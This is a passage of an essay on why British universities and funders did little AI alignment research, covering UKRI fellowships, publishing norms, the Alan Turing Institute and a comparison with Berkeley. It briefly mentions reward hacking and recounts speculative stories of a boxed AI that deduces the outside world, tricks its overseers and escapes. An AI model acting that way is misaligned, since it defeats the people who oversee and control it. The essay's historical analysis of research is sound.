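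The longer descriptions are similar. According to UKRI's *New Turing AI fellows to deliver world-class AI research*, Adrian Weller planned to study fairness, interpretability and robustness in criminal justice and healthcare. Ivan Tyukin, then at Leicester, wanted certifiable AI because he worried about wrong diagnoses, bad financial advice and car crashes. Torr received £3 million to make neural networks more reliable, with self-driving cars and medical diagnosis as the main examples.

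Some fellows did work on human-like AI, but their aim was to build it. For example, Mirella Lapata at Edinburgh received £3.9 million for a project called "Teaching Machines to Reason Like Humans".

Samuel Kaski's £4.4 million fellowship at Manchester, the largest of the five senior awards, was closer to alignment. He started from the problem that machine learning needs a precise objective, which people often can't give. UKRI's *Global leaders named as Turing AI World-Leading Researcher Fellows* warns that if the specification is imperfect, the system "will very cleverly produce results we do not want". This describes reward hacking, but Kaski intended to apply his work to drug design, synthetic biology and medical treatment.

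Kwiatkowska's grant is the clearest exception. The University of Oxford's *Marta Kwiatkowska has been awarded a five year 2.4m euro ERC Advanced* describes the grant's goal as progress towards provably robust "strong" AI, meaning AI that aims to match human intelligence. However, the official summary in CORDIS's *Robust deep learning that ensures safe and fair autonomous agents* refers to "beneficial AI" and autonomous agents, but not to human-level systems.

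Lomuscio planned to start with simple networks. In Imperial College London's *Imperial academic receives Chair in Emerging Technologies*, he said he would then move on to "large and recurrent networks". Recurrent networks process a sequence one step at a time and were a standard choice for language before transformers replaced them.

Academics wrote the proposals, so these aims are weak evidence that funders would have refused anything more ambitious. One would need to see the failed applications to separate the funders' preferences from the applicants'. The awards to Kaski and Kwiatkowska suggest that an established professor could win money for research on badly specified goals or human-level AI.

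But the schemes did encourage work with an early practical use. The fellowships were meant to bring academics together with partners in other sectors, and companies are more likely to support work on problems they already have. Thirty-nine partners promised £15.7 million towards the five senior fellows' research, almost as much as the government's £18 million.

Research councils were still treating trustworthy AI as a broad subject at the end of 2022. The University of Cambridge's *Responsible and trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2022) lists a £31.2 million funding call, with up to £25 million for one team to build a community across disciplines. Cambridge posted the notice on 1 December 2022, the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT. EPSRC supported AI safety work once another part of government wanted it, and by October 2024 it was running grants with the AI Safety Institute, according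 to the institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024).

### Publishing and supervision

Academics also have to publish, usually at established conferences. A doctoral student in Amsterdam started a discussion of this in 2023 with the forum post *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*. One commenter, who admitted to having little data, wrote that it is hard to publish at a serious AI venue without showing that something works or using theory to explain a known phenomenon. The commenter couldn't imagine how anyone would publish enough for a dissertation on aligning a fully autonomous agent with the interests of all humans.

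Narrower alignment questions could fill a thesis, even if the problem in its broadest form may not suit one. Joar Skalse, then a doctoral student at Oxford, was first author of three papers in 2022, about as many as a machine learning thesis often contains. They covered reward hacking, the limits of learning rewards from behaviour, and wrong models of human choices.

Skalse's papers also fit the commenter's account of what reviewers accept, because they use theory to explain failures that researchers already recognised. The CoinRun paper fits it too, because it demonstrated a failure in a working system. Both Krueger group papers from 2022 appeared at leading machine learning conferences. Reviewers therefore seem to have influenced how people wrote about alignment more than whether they could publish on it. Michael Cohen and his colleagues may have avoided the word "mesa" for this reason.

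Another commenter expected academics to prefer robustness and interpretability to alignment itself. British departments already had that preference, and a student who wanted to work on alignment had few potential supervisors. The University of York later opened the *UKRI AI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems (SAINTS)*, which it calls the country's first multidisciplinary PhD programme "focused solely on the safety of artificial intelligence".

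In his January 2023 interview, Krueger said that people worried about existential safety and machine learning researchers did not appreciate each other's perspectives. He gave the example of stories where an AI system that answers one yes-or-no question a day works out what the outside world is like from rounding errors in its own hardware, then tricks everyone and escapes. People who tell these stories often assume that a superintelligence could be arbitrarily clever, and Krueger said many others object to that assumption.

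His intuition was against such stories, but he wanted to test how much a system could infer from very limited data. That would turn a dispute about superintelligence into an experiment that reviewers could assess. Because he expected technical work to fall short, he also wanted researchers and the wider public to agree not to develop or deploy some systems. He needed many academics to take the risk seriously for that to happen, whether or not they worked on it.

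The two communities did have some contact. In *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, for example, MIRI interviewed the Liverpool professor about his research on verification. Researchers in both fields asked how to be confident about what an autonomous system will do, but Fisher's methods needed a program that someone could inspect.

### The academic defence

Academics could reply that peer review was right to filter out speculation about systems that did not exist, and that this left researchers free to address existing harms. A biased tool in a criminal court can harm someone now, and researchers can check whether a proposed remedy works.

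Neil Lawrence made a version of the argument for focusing on present harms to a House of Lords inquiry in September 2023. He said that "there is no form of universal intelligence that can ever dominate", and that language models reconstruct human thought from human data (House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He was more concerned about who controls the technology and how companies make money from it. He said that earlier machine learning models had created echo chambers online and made misinformation easier to share, although the models were often simple and easy to explain. If he is right, a researcher who studies only the most capable models could miss a great deal of harm.

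Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's AI taskforce, took a different view at the same hearing. When asked to choose, he called language models underhyped rather than overhyped. He said the computing resources available to a single model had grown by a factor of 100 million in a decade, and that he expected further large increases.

Lawrence was speaking for himself after the release of ChatGPT, so his evidence doesn't show what most British academics believed before 2023. Doubting that superintelligence is possible is a reason not to study how to control it, but the decision to ignore language models needs a separate defence. By 2020, anyone with access to GPT-3 could count the false statements it produced. *TruthfulQA* studied this present harm with ordinary experimental methods, so a department that cared only about current systems could have done the same work.

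### The Alan Turing Institute and language models

Critics of the Alan Turing Institute say it failed to notice the change early, although it was the national centre for data science and AI. *How not to build an AI Institute*, an essay on Alec Muffett's blog (Muffett, 2025), describes the institute as "playing defence" when interest in generative AI surged in 2023. It quotes a report by the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, which argued that people in industry had predicted some advances and warned privately of major risks, while existing government channels had failed to anticipate the technology's progress. An opinion article in UnHerd (2025) says the institute was slow to recognise the importance of large language models and often seemed lost in politicised debates about ethics.

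Jean Innes, the institute's incoming chief executive, told the Lords committee at the September 2023 hearing that researchers had known about these models for years, and Alan Turing Institute (2023) made the same point in writing. But this doesn't answer the critics, who object mainly to the institute's priorities. A better defence is that the institute had been planning a national language model, but British researchers lacked the computing power for it.

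In its written evidence, the institute said that nobody could predict what larger models would do, and that the risks of more capable AI would remain difficult to assess without better tests. It recommended giving academics early access to frontier models. Its summary of the risks covers fraud, cyberattacks, weapons, false information, bias and environmental damage, but not people losing control of AI. The omission may be partly because the committee had asked about the next three years.

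The institute's structure may explain its slow response just as well as its researchers' attitudes do. More than a dozen universities backed it. Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024) reports that independent reviewers found clear value in its work but thought its governance was holding back its national role. The Cambridge slides *Ten years of Turing* (2025) call the original arrangement "daft" because it was both exclusive and fragmented. They also say that informal government pressure undermined the independence of the research.

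Innes later argued that the institute's founders had designed it for data science and that advances in AI meant it had to modernise. Slashdot's *Alan Turing Institute Plans Revamp in Face of Criticism and Technological Change* summarises a report that the institute planned to close or transfer almost a quarter of its 101 projects and concentrate on defence, the environment and health. An institute with that many projects could employ people who understood language models and still do little work on them. Even the new priorities were areas for applying AI, so they did not make the safety of frontier models a main subject.

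### What Berkeley had that Britain lacked

Berkeley offers a way to test these explanations. Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI there in 2016, as part of an ordinary university. Its students had to publish papers and write theses, companies hired away Berkeley's researchers too, and the centre had far less computing power than OpenAI or DeepMind. But it had a senior professor who openly wanted to work on controlling advanced AI, and it had dedicated funding, starting with about $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy.

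Students there did write theses on alignment. Dylan Hadfield-Menell wrote *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) and went on to a faculty post at MIT. The ordinary demands of academic life therefore did not prevent such work, at least in a strong department with a willing supervisor.

The comparison can't separate the effect of the professor from the effect of the money, since a donor who wants to fund alignment research has to find someone to lead it. Russell also co-wrote the standard AI textbook, which gave him a standing with students and reviewers that a new lecturer would lack. Berkeley was close to MIRI, OpenAI and many people who worried about advanced AI, and American doctorates usually last longer than British ones, which leaves students more time for a risky topic.

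Berkeley is also exceptional. Most American computing departments had no comparable centre, so the lack of one in a typical British department needs no special explanation. Oxford is more puzzling, because it had FHI nearby. FHI may have given interested researchers and donors somewhere else to go, and so reduced the pressure on the computing department to start its own group.

Cambridge allows a comparison within Britain, because the research councils, conferences and thesis rules were the same before and after Krueger arrived in 2021. Its engineering department already had strong machine learning researchers. Krueger's first two outside grants came to less than a tenth of Berkeley's starting sum, but within about two years he had seven doctoral students. Although some of them might have looked for an alignment project anyway, because rapid progress in language models was making the subject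 more attractive, they needed a supervisor in a Cambridge department to do one there.
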